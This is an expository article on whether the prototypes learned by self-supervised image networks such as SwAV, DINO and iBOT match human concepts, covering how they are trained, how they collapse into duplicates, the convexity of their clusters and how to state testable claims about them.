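# Whether learned prototypes in self-supervised networks match human concepts, and how to test it

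## Prototypes in self-supervised networks

A self-supervised network is a neural network that learns from targets made from the data itself, without human labels. Many such networks, most of them built for images, assign each input to the most similar of a set of learned vectors, called prototypes. The inputs assigned to the same prototype form a cluster. People who look through a cluster often recognise something in it, such as zebras, car headlights or dogs' ears. They may then say that the prototype for a cluster of zebras stands for the concept "zebra". A concept here is any category or property that people can recognise in new cases, whether or not they have a word for it.

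Whether a particular prototype matches a human concept has to be tested empirically, and a few images are rarely enough to decide. The meaning of a match also depends on where the prototype came from, and the methods differ on this more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

### Training without labels

To train the network on a photograph of a dog, a program cuts two random rectangles out of it, resizes them, shifts their colours and may blur one. These are two views of the same photograph. An encoder, the part of the network that turns an input into a vector, maps each view to a point in the representation space, where distance or angle serves as similarity. Training adjusts the network until both views receive the same assignment to the prototypes. The network receives no label for the dog, and its only training signal is that the two views came from the same photograph.

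Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Prototypes Collapse*, give the assignment in a form that covers most current methods. Let *h* be the encoded view, a row of *D* numbers, and let *C* be a table with *K* columns, each column being one prototype. Then

$$z = hC, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(z/\tau).$$

The first step takes the dot product of the view's vector with each prototype, which yields *K* similarity scores. If all the vectors have length one, each score is the cosine of the angle between the view and a prototype. The softmax then divides each score by a temperature τ, raises *e* to that power, and divides each result by the total, so that the final values are positive and sum to one. A lower temperature concentrates the probability on the most similar prototype. If a view has similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 to three prototypes, the softmax assigns them probabilities of about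 95, 5 and 0.1 percent at τ = 0.1, and about 45, 33 and 22 percent at τ = 1.

These probabilities are relative, so an image that resembles none of the prototypes still gets a probability for each one and is assigned to the cluster whose prototype matches it best.

The usual loss for comparing two views is the cross-entropy −Σ *q* log *p*, where *q* is the assignment of one view and *p* that of the other. The loss is small when *p* is high wherever *q* is high. A network can reach perfect agreement without learning anything if it maps every image to the same point. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025) surveys the techniques used to prevent this collapse. The choice of technique also affects how large the clusters are, so it matters when interpreting prototypes.

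### Where the prototypes come from

In DeepCluster, prototypes are a by-product of clustering between rounds of training. In *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained it on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, without using the categories. Before each pass through the data, they ran every image through the network and grouped the resulting vectors with k-means, an algorithm that places *k* centres to keep the squared distances from the vectors to their nearest centres small. They then trained the network to predict each image's cluster number, which served as its pseudo-label. To keep the clusters from collapsing, they refilled any cluster that became empty and sampled training images evenly across clusters.

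The centres play no further part in this. As *DDCL* (2026) points out, k-means sits outside the computation that gradient training can adjust. DeepCluster's next pass produces a new set of clusters with no correspondence to the old one. The layer that predicts pseudo-labels therefore has to start from scratch, and a description such as "cluster 17 is zebras" applies only to one moment in training. Caron and colleagues compared successive clusterings on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that one grouping determines the other. The agreement rose during training but levelled off below 0.8, so many images kept changing clusters.

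SwAV made the prototypes parameters of the network, learned jointly with the encoder by gradient descent. In *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*, Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020) trained the network to predict the prototype assignment of one view of an image from another view, hence the name "swapping assignments between views". They prevented collapse by requiring the prototypes to divide each batch of images equally. With 3,000 prototypes, each gets about 430 ImageNet images on average, whatever the natural sizes of the categories. An ImageNet category has about 1,300 images, so even a sensible grouping would have to split most categories.

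Like SwAV, DINO learns prototype vectors, but it trains the network differently. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained a "student" network to match the prototype assignments of a "teacher", whose weights are a running average of the student's past weights. The teacher receives only global crops, which typically cover more than half of the image. The student also receives several small local crops. Two operations on the teacher's scores prevent collapse. Centering subtracts a running mean so that no single prototype dominates, and a low temperature keeps the scores from spreading evenly over all the prototypes. Unlike SwAV's rule, these operations don't require clusters of equal size.

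The DINO paper mostly uses the term "output dimensions" for what others call prototypes. But DINO's last layer, which has 65,536 outputs by default, follows the design of SwAV's prototype layer. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023), which describes DINO's successor, calls the outputs of the corresponding layer "prototype scores".

One can also run k-means on the vectors from any trained encoder, including one that never had prototypes. Oquab and colleagues clustered web images by their vectors from an earlier self-supervised network, so that they could draw images similar to those in small curated collections. Here the analyst chooses the number of clusters, and the centres are not part of the network. If zebras gather around one centre, they lie close together in the representation space, but this is a weaker claim than saying that the network has a zebra prototype.

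### Prototypes for images and prototypes for patches

In the examples so far, the encoder produces one vector for a whole view. A vision transformer, the architecture behind most recent models, also produces a vector for each small square, or patch, of the image. A 224 by 224 pixel image divided into 16 by 16 pixel patches yields 196 patch vectors, plus one vector that gathers information from the entire image.

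Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *iBOT*, trained both kinds at once. Their method hides some patches from the student and trains it to predict the prototype assignments that the teacher, which sees those patches, computes for them. They kept these assignments as probabilities instead of choosing a single prototype because they considered the meaning of a lone patch ambiguous. In iBOT, the whole-image vector and the patch vectors share one set of 8,192 prototypes. Oquab and colleagues found that separate sets worked better at larger scale, so DINOv2 uses one set for images and another for patches. DINOv3, released in 2025, keeps both objectives, according to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025).

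It has to be clear whether a claim about a prototype concerns whole images or patches. An image prototype that responds to photographs of zebras could plausibly represent "zebra", but a patch prototype that responds to the same photographs might represent stripes or a leg. Transformer layers also pass information between patches, so a patch vector can contain information about the patch's surroundings, and two patches may share a prototype because of something that neither of them shows.

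### Why the groups might follow meaning

A convolutional network, the older architecture in which small filters slide across the image, produces slightly informative features even before training. Caron and colleagues cite a result in which a classifier on top of an untrained network reached 12 percent accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.1 percent. Clustering can start from that weak signal and strengthen it, which helps explain why some structure appears.

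Requiring the crops to agree helps the encoder learn what they share. If one crop shows the dog's head and the other its back legs, the encoder can't rely on exact position, size or colour, because the alterations have scrambled these. The crops still share mainly the fact that they come from the same dog, in the same place, in the same photograph. There are also far fewer prototypes than images, so many different photographs have to share one.

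Until recently, it was unclear which part of the training method makes DINO-style networks work. Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026), in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, retrained these networks on ImageNet, removing one part of the method at a time. Their main test, semantic correspondence, takes the patch vector at a marked point in one picture, such as a cat's ear, finds the most similar patch vector in a picture of another cat, and checks whether that patch is close to the matching point. They also measured classification by letting the ten most similar labelled images vote on an image's category.

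| Training condition | Semantic correspondence (%) | Category vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe: global and local crops, patch prediction | 42.5 | 80.4 |
| Global and local crops, no patch prediction | 32.0 | 79.1 |
| Two global crops only | 31.2 | 72.4 |
| One crop region, altered only in colour and similar properties | 20.1 | 22.4 |
| One global crop with eight local crops | 10.6 | 47.0 |
| Global crops from different images of one category | 7.3 | 31.0 |
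| Patch prediction only | 6.8 | 1.8 |

Agreement between two large, geometrically different views of the same image accounts for 31.2 points of the 42.5-point effect. Local crops help classification a good deal but add almost nothing to correspondence. Patch prediction adds about ten points when combined with the global views, but fails almost completely on its own.

The row I would not have predicted is a bad fit for the folk explanation of these networks.

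Correspondence fell to 7.3 when the network was trained on pairs of crops from different images of the same category, such as two photographs of zebras, even though this pairing uses label information that the normal training recipe lacks. Sunagad and colleagues conclude that the network needs displaced views of the same object, and that views of different objects from the same category can't replace them.

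The two columns also rank some conditions differently. The condition with one global crop and eight local crops scores higher than the colour-only condition on classification but lower on correspondence, so the claim that the representation follows meaning can be true on one measure and doubtful on another.

The study measured patch vectors and whole-image vectors, but not the prototypes. It helps explain why the space around the prototypes has a meaningful layout, but doesn't show whether any given prototype sits in the middle of a category. All the runs used only ImageNet, whereas DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images, and the balance between ingredients may change at that scale. Other families of self-supervised methods may also behave differently.

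### Why nothing guarantees it

The loss rewards agreement between views and has no term for human concepts. The network can therefore use any property that survives cropping and recolouring and differs between photographs, such as an animal's species or a blurred background. In the last convolutional layer of DeepCluster, Caron and colleagues found some units that responded to images containing particular objects and two that seemed to respond to background blur and depth of field. Zhou and colleagues show patch groups in iBOT for headlights and dogs' ears, as well as for striped textures and curly surfaces. "Striped texture" and "zebra" are different concepts, but a page of zebra pictures would fit both, so the pictures alone can't show which one a prototype matches.

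In an appendix to the SwAV paper, Caron and colleagues replaced the learned prototypes with random vectors and never updated them. A simple classifier on top of the finished network reached 73.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.9 percent with learned prototypes. They remark that the prototypes "are not strongly encouraged to be categorical" and serve mainly to contrast different views. A network can therefore perform well without its prototypes having found the natural categories in the data, so high accuracy is poor evidence about what a prototype means. The clusters may still be meaningful, since the encoder can arrange similar images around a random vector.

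The number of prototypes need not match the number of human categories. Varying it between 3,000 and 100,000 changed SwAV's accuracy by at most 0.3 points, and DeepCluster did best with 10,000 clusters on data with 1,000 categories. Some prototypes are also near-duplicates, because many can converge to nearly the same vector during training, which Arteaga and colleagues call partial prototype collapse.

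### How papers show a prototype

A prototype is a list of numbers, so researchers illustrate it with examples. The standard method is to score every image or patch in a collection against the prototype and show the few that score highest. Zhou and colleagues showed the 36 patches with the highest confidence from ImageNet's validation images, each inside a window five times as wide so that readers could tell what the patch belonged to. Those 50,000 images contain about 9.8 million patches. If the patches were spread evenly over 8,192 prototypes, each prototype would have about 1,200, and the 36 shown would be the top 3 percent.

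A heatmap often accompanies the examples. The program computes the similarity to the prototype at every position in the encoder's grid, enlarges this coarse map to the size of the photograph, and overlays it in colour. Warm areas mark where the match is strongest, but the map doesn't show why they match. A warm patch on a bird's head could be due to the shape of the head, its colour, or its contrast with the sky.

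### Part-prototype classifiers

Much of what researchers know about how prototypes fail comes from part-prototype classifiers, a related family of models. These are trained with labels, so findings about them should be applied to self-supervised networks with care. They are relevant because their designers presented the prototypes as explanations of the model's decisions, which gave other researchers a specific claim to test.

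The original model is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, applied to photographs of 200 bird species. A convolutional encoder turns each photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 vectors. A prototype layer then compares each of the 49 vectors with each prototype. There are ten prototypes per species, 2,000 in all. If *d* is the distance between a grid vector and a prototype, the similarity is

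$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon},$$

with ε a small positive number. This is large when the two nearly coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. The layer keeps only the highest of the 49 values, which measures how strongly the part appears anywhere in the picture. A final layer adds up the 2,000 values with weights to give a score for every species. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 on a prototype for that species' head and 1.447 on one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

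Training has three stages. In the first, the encoder and the prototypes are learned together from the species labels. The loss penalizes wrong answers, pulls some patch of each image towards a prototype of its own species, and pushes the image's patches away from the prototypes of other species. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from any training image of the same species. Each prototype is then the encoding of a piece of a real photograph, and the model can display that piece. The third stage adjusts the weights of the final layer, driving most links between a prototype and other species towards zero.

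To display a prototype, Chen and colleagues enlarge its similarity map to cover the source photograph and draw the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5 percent of values. They report that the nearest patches to a prototype generally share one meaning, such as the head of a black-footed albatross. Prototypes whose nearest patches came from mixed species usually showed background, and the model can drop them automatically. Accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than with the same encoders without a prototype layer.

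*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of the field, lists three reasons people consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the last layer is a simple linear model, the decision rests only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two are facts about the architecture, but the third depends on how people would see the prototypes, which no architecture can guarantee. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) say that meeting the third condition requires the network to treat two patches as similar exactly when a person would. They constructed cases where the network treats patches as similar but a person would not, and cases where the reverse is true.

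Self-supervised prototypes depend on the same assumption, but there is less to support it. No class label ties a prototype to one category, and usually no step projects it onto the encoding of a real image, so a prototype in SwAV or DINO may not match any image's encoding. The images shown beside it are its nearest neighbours, which may not be very close to it.

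## Stating what a prototype is claimed to mean

Suppose the images nearest to a prototype all show zebras, and a paper prints nine of them with the remark that the prototype "represents zebras". The remark could express any of five claims, and a result that refutes one may not refute the others.

| Claim | What it asserts about the zebra prototype | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | People who have seen some images from the cluster can pick out further ones | They do no better than guessing |
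| Membership | The cluster contains the zebras and nothing else | Many of its images show no zebra, or many zebras fall in other clusters |
| Description | People who know only the word "zebra" can pick out the cluster's images | People who go by the word pick the wrong images |
| Similarity | Images lie close together in the representation space when people find them alike, and far apart when people don't | The distances disagree with people's judgments |
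| Use | The network's output depends on the prototype, because the prototype detects zebras | The output stays the same without the prototype, or depends on it for some other reason |

Some of these claims can be true and others false simply because of cluster size. With 3,000 prototypes, an average SwAV cluster is only about a third the size of an ImageNet category. If every image in such a cluster shows a zebra, people will find it coherent, and the word "zebra" will separate it from nearly everything else in ImageNet. But the membership claim is false, because about two thirds of the zebra images are in other clusters.

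A network's output can't depend on k-means centres that an analyst computed afterwards, so the use claim fails for those centres even if they closely match the concept of a zebra.

A network can also use prototypes that are not coherent. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) trained the label-based classifier ProtoPNet on computer-generated scenes of solids. Each of three classes had its own combination of three shapes, such as a cube, a sphere and a cone. For one class, every prototype showed the background rather than the shapes, yet these prototypes still contributed to a high test accuracy.

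People may see what a set of images has in common but lack words for it, so a set can be coherent without being easy to describe. Experimenters can measure coherence and description separately by showing examples to one group of people and only a phrase to another.

The similarity claim is the most demanding, since it concerns distances as well as which images are in the cluster. A cluster might contain every zebra and nothing else while the encoder arranges the zebras inside it by the colour of the ground. Hoffmann and colleagues set a condition of this kind for ProtoPNet, that the network treat two patches as similar exactly when a person would. One way to test a similarity claim is the odd-one-out task. People look at three pictures and say which one doesn't belong, and the experimenter checks whether the encoder places the other two closest together.

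### Which images would separate the readings

After choosing one of the five claims, a researcher still has to say what "zebra" means in it. Zebras have stripes, and people often photograph them on grassland, so the prototype might track the animal, stripes, or striped animals on grassland. Nine good pictures of zebras fit all three readings, but other pictures may fit only some of them. The table gives the similarity score that each reading predicts.

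| Image | Tracks the animal | Tracks stripes | Tracks striped animals on grassland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra in a concrete zoo yard | high | high | low |
| Zebra on grassland, stripes edited out | high | low | low |
| Striped deckchair on a beach | low | high | low |
| Tiger in long grass | low | high | high |
| Grassland with no animal | low | low | low |

The empty grassland is there to catch a further possibility, that the prototype tracks grassland by itself.

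Real scores will be less clear-cut than this. A prototype that tracks a combination of stripes and horse-like shape might give the tiger a middling score. The zebra without stripes is unlike anything in the training data, so its low score could come from the editing itself rather than the missing stripes. Scoring an equally crude edit that keeps the stripes would control for that.

The comparison also needs the similarity scores, not just the cluster assignments. A striped deckchair may score high on the zebra prototype but higher on a prototype for garden furniture. It is then assigned to the furniture cluster, and anyone who checks only the zebra cluster will miss evidence that the zebra prototype responds to stripes. Conversely, an image that resembles no prototype may be assigned to the zebra cluster with a low score.

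A heatmap can suggest the wrong meaning for a patch prototype. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed DINOv2 with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to express another network's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. This one had 32,000 directions, with eight active for each patch. People interpret these directions from examples and heatmaps, as they do the separate prototypes from DINOv2's own training.

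For several ImageNet categories, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three directions that mattered most for classification was active everywhere in the picture except on the animal. When Fel and colleagues masked the animal, the activity in the background disappeared. They call these "Elsewhere" concepts, and summarise their content as "not the object, but the object exists". From the heatmap alone, a reader would conclude that the classifier was relying on the background.

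A patch prototype that activates on the grass around zebras could also be responding to the zebras. If its score on the grass drops when someone erases the zebra from the image, "grassland" is the wrong name for it.

This draws on an old distinction between a concept's members and its meaning, which determines whether something new would be a member. In a collection where the only striped things are zebras on grassland, "zebra", "striped" and "striped animal on grassland" have the same members, so counting labels within that collection can't distinguish them. A claim about membership therefore holds only for a particular set of images. Anyone who claims that the prototype means "zebra" is predicting how it will respond to images outside that set, and only such images can test the claim.

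### Good examples and uncertain edges

Eleanor Rosch's *Principles of Categorization* reports that people overwhelmingly agree on how good an example of a category something is, even when they dispute the category's boundaries. They confirm faster that a typical member belongs, and children learn the good examples first. English speakers also mark the difference when they call a penguin "technically" a bird, which nobody says of a robin. The experimental findings contradict the traditional view, which Rosch and Mervis (1975) describe in order to reject it, that everything meeting a category's criteria belongs to it fully and equally.

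This makes a page of top-scoring images weaker evidence than it looks. The page shows the centre of the cluster, and people agree most readily about the central examples of a category. A prototype could match "zebra" perfectly among clear side views in daylight but fail on foals, distant herds and zebras half hidden by trees, and the membership claim depends on those cases too.

Typicality ratings can also test the similarity claim. If the encoder's distances follow human judgment, images that people rate as better examples of a zebra should lie closer to the prototype. If the similarity score instead rises with the amount of grass in the picture, the claim would be false, even if every image in the cluster were a zebra.

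A claim about typical zebras should specify whether images are ranked by raw similarity or by assignment probability, since the two rankings can differ. Raw similarity measures only how close an image is to one prototype, while assignment probability also depends on how far the image is from the other prototypes. Assignment probability may be the better counterpart to typicality, because Rosch reports that the most typical members of a category share many attributes with its other members and few with members of contrasting categories.

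The word "prototype" means different things in Rosch's psychology and in clustering networks. For Rosch, prototypes are the cases people judge to be the clearest examples of a category, and a single prototype for an everyday category is a "convenient grammatical fiction". She insists that the findings on typicality don't establish how the mind represents categories. So they aren't evidence that people store a central point for "zebra", as a clustering network does for each cluster. And a network can store central points without its clusters resembling human categories.

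### Why every cluster is convex

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors has a more geometric theory of concepts, which seems well suited to prototypes. In his conceptual spaces, distance stands for dissimilarity, and the dimensions are qualities such as hue, pitch or temperature. He proposes that natural concepts, roughly those that people find easy to learn and useful, occupy convex regions. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. So if two shades are both red, every shade between them should be red too.

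Clusters around prototypes have this property, and it takes only a few lines to show why. A vector *x* belongs to prototype *p*<sub>i</sub> rather than to another prototype *p*<sub>j</sub> when

$$\lVert x-p_i\rVert^2 < \lVert x-p_j\rVert^2.$$

Multiplying out both sides gives a term ‖*x*‖² on each, and these cancel. What remains is

$$\lVert p_i\rVert^2 - 2\,x\cdot p_i \;<\; \lVert p_j\rVert^2 - 2\,x\cdot p_j.$$

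Both sides of the inequality are linear in *x*, because *x* appears only in dot products. If two vectors *x* and *y* both satisfy the inequality, so does every point between them, *tx* + (1 − *t*)*y* with *t* between 0 and 1. Multiplying the inequality for *x* by *t* and the one for *y* by 1 − *t*, then adding the two, gives the inequality for that point. This works for every rival prototype *p*<sub>j</sub>, so the whole line segment belongs to *p*<sub>i</sub>.

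The argument is shorter for SwAV and DINO, which assign an input to the prototype with the largest dot product, because the condition *x* · *p*<sub>i</sub> > *x* · *p*<sub>j</sub> is already linear in *x*. The softmax doesn't change the order of the scores. If the vectors have length one, a point between two inputs is shorter than that, but rescaling it to length one doesn't change which prototype has the largest dot product. The supplement to *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2025) proves both the nearest-prototype case and the softmax case.

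The guarantee depends on the distance measure. Gärdenfors and Williams point out in *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces* that the regions need not be convex under Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences along each dimension. The regions are still star-shaped, meaning that everything between a member and its prototype belongs to the region.

The proof holds whatever the prototypes are, so convexity can't show that a cluster matches a concept. When Caron and colleagues gave SwAV random vectors for prototypes, those vectors also divided the space into convex cells. A flat cut through a convex region of zebras leaves two convex pieces, and neither has to be a recognisable category. A convex cell can also hold zebras at one end and pedestrian crossings at the other.

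Gärdenfors's own proposal avoids this problem. *Criteria of naturalness in conceptual spaces*, by Strößner, quotes his 1990 wording, that a property is "natural only if the region is convex". This makes convexity a requirement for naturalness, not proof of it, and Douven and Gärdenfors (2019), in *What are natural concepts?*, treat it as an open question which regions are natural. Hernández-Conde objected in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* that nothing guarantees convexity. Gärdenfors replied in *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces* that nothing should, since a criterion guaranteed to hold "would have no empirical content". A prototype's cell is guaranteed to be convex, so by the same reasoning its convexity has no empirical content.

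His theory also concerns a different space from the encoder's. Researchers often construct a conceptual space from people's ratings of how dissimilar things are, as *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) explains, whereas an encoder's distances come from training. A region that is convex in one space may be non-convex or split into pieces in the other.

In the theory, a full concept involves several spaces. "Apple" combines regions for colour, shape and taste, each weighted by how much it matters. Hernández-Conde offered a counterexample in swans, which are black or white but no shade in between. Gärdenfors answered that colour doesn't determine what counts as a swan, and that people would call a yellow bird a swan if it were like one in every other way. Most people would presumably still call a zebra without stripes a zebra. If the zebra prototype's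 score collapses when the stripes are removed, the encoder gives pattern more weight than the human concept does.

### A kind of convexity that can fail

A more informative test measures whether paths through the data between items in a category stay within that category. In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) linked each item's vector to its ten nearest neighbours. They then found the shortest path along these links between pairs of items from the same class, and recorded the share of intermediate items that belonged to that class. The classes came from a simple classifier trained on top of the frozen network. With random labels, this share is about one divided by the number of classes.

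The scores were well above that level in self-supervised networks for images, speech, text, body movement and blood cells. In the last layer, where the classifier's regions are convex by construction, the path score fell short of 100 percent, sometimes well short, so it measures something the geometry doesn't guarantee. A class's score before fine-tuning (further training with labels) correlated only weakly (0.22) with how well the network recognised that class afterwards.

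The supplement to the 2025 version applies the same score to clusters, comparing 24 ways of clustering 5,000 images from 100 ImageNet categories. Clusterings with higher path scores agreed better with the ImageNet labels, with a correlation of 0.63 or 0.91 depending on the measure of agreement. This supports using the score as a rough check on a whole clustering, but a good average score is weak evidence about any one prototype. Some of the clusterings also had ten clusters and others a hundred, which may account for part of the correlation.

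Some evidence also bears on the similarity claim. In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found that convexity correlates with agreement between vision transformers and people on the odd-one-out task. Convexity and agreement are separate quantities, so a high convexity score can't replace asking people.

### What a useful prototype needs

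Sinhamahapatra and colleagues list four properties that prototypes should have if people are to use them to assess a model. Each prototype should correspond to something people recognise and differ in meaning from the others. It should respond to the same thing at any size, position or angle, and be relevant to the model's task. They were considering classifiers trained on labels, and each property needs some qualification for self-supervised prototypes.

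Recognisability is the property closest to the coherence claim. In a study with 15 people and ten ImageNet classes, participants who saw a class's ProtoPNet prototypes named the class correctly 98 percent of the time, but they found only 27 percent of the individual prototypes fully useful for identifying it. For ProtoTree, a related model that arranges prototypes in a decision tree, the figures were 55 and 20 percent. People can identify a class from a set of ten prototypes even if most of them are obscure, so a correct answer is poor evidence that any single prototype is recognisable.

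People can recognise a prototype without having a name for it. Rosch describes research on American Sign Language in which middle-level categories such as "chair" mostly had single signs, while broader and narrower categories often had none. Whether people have a name also depends on what they know. Rosch expected her participants' most useful level for living things to be "oak" or "maple", but it was "tree", apparently because they knew too little about the differences between trees. A botanist might have a word for a cluster that other people can recognise but not name. The description claim would then be true for botanists but false for most people, even though the network is the same.

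One reason to require that prototypes differ from one another is to save the reader time. Five of the ten prototypes that ProtoPNet learned for the western grebe, a water bird, showed the neck. Each of the five can still stand for a grebe's neck, but repetition matters for claims about membership, because several prototypes may have to share one concept. If several share the concept of a zebra, the sensible claim is that their clusters together contain the zebras.

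A prototype may not need to match only one concept. One that responds to both zebras and pedestrian crossings would detect zebras well in wildlife camera images but poorly in images of city streets. Fel and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 builds a patch vector by adding up several positions, such as rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. If they are right, the prototype nearest to a patch may often reflect a mixture of these.

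Networks can learn to keep such properties apart, but the one in *Interactive Disentanglement* (Stammer, Memmel and colleagues, 2021) needed help from people. It has separate sets of prototypes for colour, shape and size, and it trained on pairs of simple figures along with information about which properties each pair shared. For example, a pair of figures in two different blues, marked as sharing a colour, taught it which range of shades to treat as blue. Ordinary self-supervised networks are trained without this information.

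Whether a prototype should ignore scale and rotation depends on the concept. A prototype for a grebe's head should still match when the camera is tilted. ProtoPNet did badly at this. After Sinhamahapatra and colleagues rotated one photograph of a grebe by 25 degrees, one of its three closest prototypes was a piece of background from a photograph of another species. But Fel and colleagues found directions in DINOv2 for vertical and for horizontal lines, and a detector of vertical lines has to respond to rotation. Random crops vary an object's size and position but not its angle, so there is less reason to expect a self-supervised network to ignore rotation than scale.

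Relevance to the task is the hardest criterion to apply to self-supervised networks, because their training has no labelled task. Even for classifiers, judging prototypes by relevance confuses how people want the model to decide with how it does decide. For example, several of ProtoPNet's prototypes for "snowmobile" showed background. They look irrelevant, but if the classifier relies on the background, an accurate explanation has to include it.

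### A template for the claim

With so many ways to read "represents zebras", it is easy to look at the results first and then choose the reading that fits them. Writing the claim down before the test prevents this. It should take a form like the following:

> Prototype [number, layer and saved version of the network; whole images or patches] matches [concept, with a rule for doubtful cases] in the sense of [coherence, membership, description, similarity or use]. The claim is false if [measure] is below [threshold] on [data, including look-alikes].

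The saved version of the network matters because prototypes move during training, and in DeepCluster the cluster numbers change meaning at every pass through the data. The test data should leave out the images that first suggested the concept, since those were bound to fit. The threshold depends on how the claim will be used. Someone searching an archive for zebra photographs can tolerate errors that would ruin a count of zebras in a reserve.

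Filled in for the zebra prototype, with invented numbers, the template might read:

> Whole-image prototype 17 in the network's final saved version matches "zebra" in the sense of membership. A picture counts as a zebra image if it shows any part of a real zebra, in any setting; toys and drawings don't count. The test images are the ImageNet validation images plus 200 new photographs each of tigers, striped cloth, and zebras away from grassland. The claim is false unless at least 90 percent of the images in the prototype's cluster show a zebra and at least 80 percent of the zebra images fall in that cluster.

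## Choosing which prototypes and examples to examine

To find out how many of a network's prototypes match human concepts, a researcher has to choose which prototypes to examine and which images represent each one. A bad choice at either step can predetermine the result. It helps to count the distinct prototypes first, because the number in the network's settings is often far higher than the number of distinct ones.

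### Counting distinct prototypes

Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2024), in *On Partial Prototype Collapse in the DINO Family of Self-Supervised Methods*, gave a formal definition of partial prototype collapse, the merging of many prototypes during training. Scale every prototype to length one, choose one of them, *v*, as a representative, and treat any prototype *c* as its copy if

$$1 - v\cdot c < \epsilon.$$

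The procedure continues until every prototype is either a representative or a copy of one. The number of representatives is the number of distinct prototypes. The usual ε is 0.025, which puts a copy within about 12.8 degrees of its representative.

The count depends a little on which representatives one picks. Three prototypes at 0, 10 and 20 degrees along an arc form one group if the middle one is the representative, but two groups if the first one is. This may be part of the reason why published counts for similar networks differ slightly. Arteaga and colleagues counted these:

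| Network | Initial prototypes | Distinct prototypes after training | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 60,000 | 908 | 1.5% |
| CARP | 65,536 | 7,052 | 10.8% |
| iBOT | 8,192 | 3,057 | 37.3% |
| CAPI | 16,384 | 16,383 | over 99.9% |
| DINOv2, whole images | 131,072 | 2,556 | 2.0% |
| DINOv2, patches | 131,072 | 110,201 | 84.1% |

CARP compares views within random subsets of its prototypes, and CAPI predicts the prototype assignments of hidden patches. The DINOv2 figures come from another team's reproduction, because DINOv2's developers had not released the original prototypes. The originals may give different counts.

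Govindarajan and colleagues counted 1,669 distinct prototypes among SwAV's 3,000. Merging the duplicates raises the average cluster size from about 430 ImageNet images to about 770, which is still much smaller than a whole category.

Adding prototypes doesn't necessarily add clusters. When Govindarajan and colleagues started a variant of iBOT with anywhere from about 2,000 to 10,000 prototypes, the number of distinct ones hardly changed.

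Statistics on how evenly a network uses its prototypes can't replace the count. *DINO Eats Geometry* (2026), which describes a self-supervised network for sign language, reports the entropy of prototype use on a scale where 1 means that all 8,192 prototypes get equal use. The network scored 1.000 before training and between 0.93 and 0.95 after 300,000 updates. A network with 8,192 identical prototypes would also score 1, since each would get the same share.

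### Why prototypes merge

Most safeguards against total collapse push the network to spread its images evenly over the prototypes. Govindarajan and colleagues point out that duplicating prototypes is an easy way to do this. Suppose one prototype attracts 5 percent of all images, while an even spread would give each prototype 0.1 percent. If the network had fifty copies of that prototype, any image would score equally on all fifty, and the softmax would divide the probability equally among them, leaving each copy with 0.1 percent. The spread would then look even, although the encoder had learned no new distinction. In the DINO and iBOT networks they examined, prototypes with more copies tended to attract a larger share of the images.

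Arteaga and colleagues trace the problem to training the prototypes and the encoder on the same loss. The prototypes can then become more alike in ways that lower the loss without making the encoder's vectors more informative. Once two prototypes coincide, they receive identical updates and can't separate again. In networks with no safeguard against this, two thirds of the prototypes had already collapsed after ten passes through the data.

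To test their explanation, they trained CARP's prototypes with a separate objective. The prototypes were the centres of a Gaussian mixture, a statistical model that describes data as overlapping clouds, and each centre moved towards the weighted average of the image vectors assigned to it. The encoder was trained against these centres, but its loss did not update them. All the prototypes stayed distinct, even with ε raised to 0.5, which requires them to be at least 60 degrees apart. Ordinary CARP lost about 90 percent of its prototypes at ε = 0.025. CAPI, which separates only the teacher's prototypes from the encoder's loss, kept about 38 percent at ε = 0.5.

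This is good evidence that separate training prevents collapse, but weaker evidence that joint training causes it, because the experiment also replaced the whole procedure for learning prototypes. The form of the loss matters too. *DDCL* proves that merged prototypes stay merged under one clustering loss, while under another the smallest gap between prototypes grows.

An earlier remedy keeps the joint training and adds a penalty for crowding. Govindarajan and colleagues add the term

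$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log d_k,$$

where *d*<sub>k</sub> is the distance from prototype *k* to its nearest neighbour among the other prototypes. The term grows without limit as that distance approaches zero. In a short training run with 8,192 prototypes, all of them stayed distinct when the penalty had a weight of 0.1, compared with 1,045 without it.

The penalty also changes what the prototypes represent. Without it, one network had a single cluster of duck pictures, but with it the same pictures formed three finer clusters. A claim about the "duck" prototype in the network without the penalty may therefore not apply to any prototype in the network with it.

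Having more distinct prototypes doesn't always improve a network. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of more than 8,000 species, Arteaga and colleagues found that the penalty raised DINO's accuracy from 45.3 to 49.0 percent, but separate training lowered it to 36.2 percent. They attribute the drop to DINO's sensitivity to its settings.

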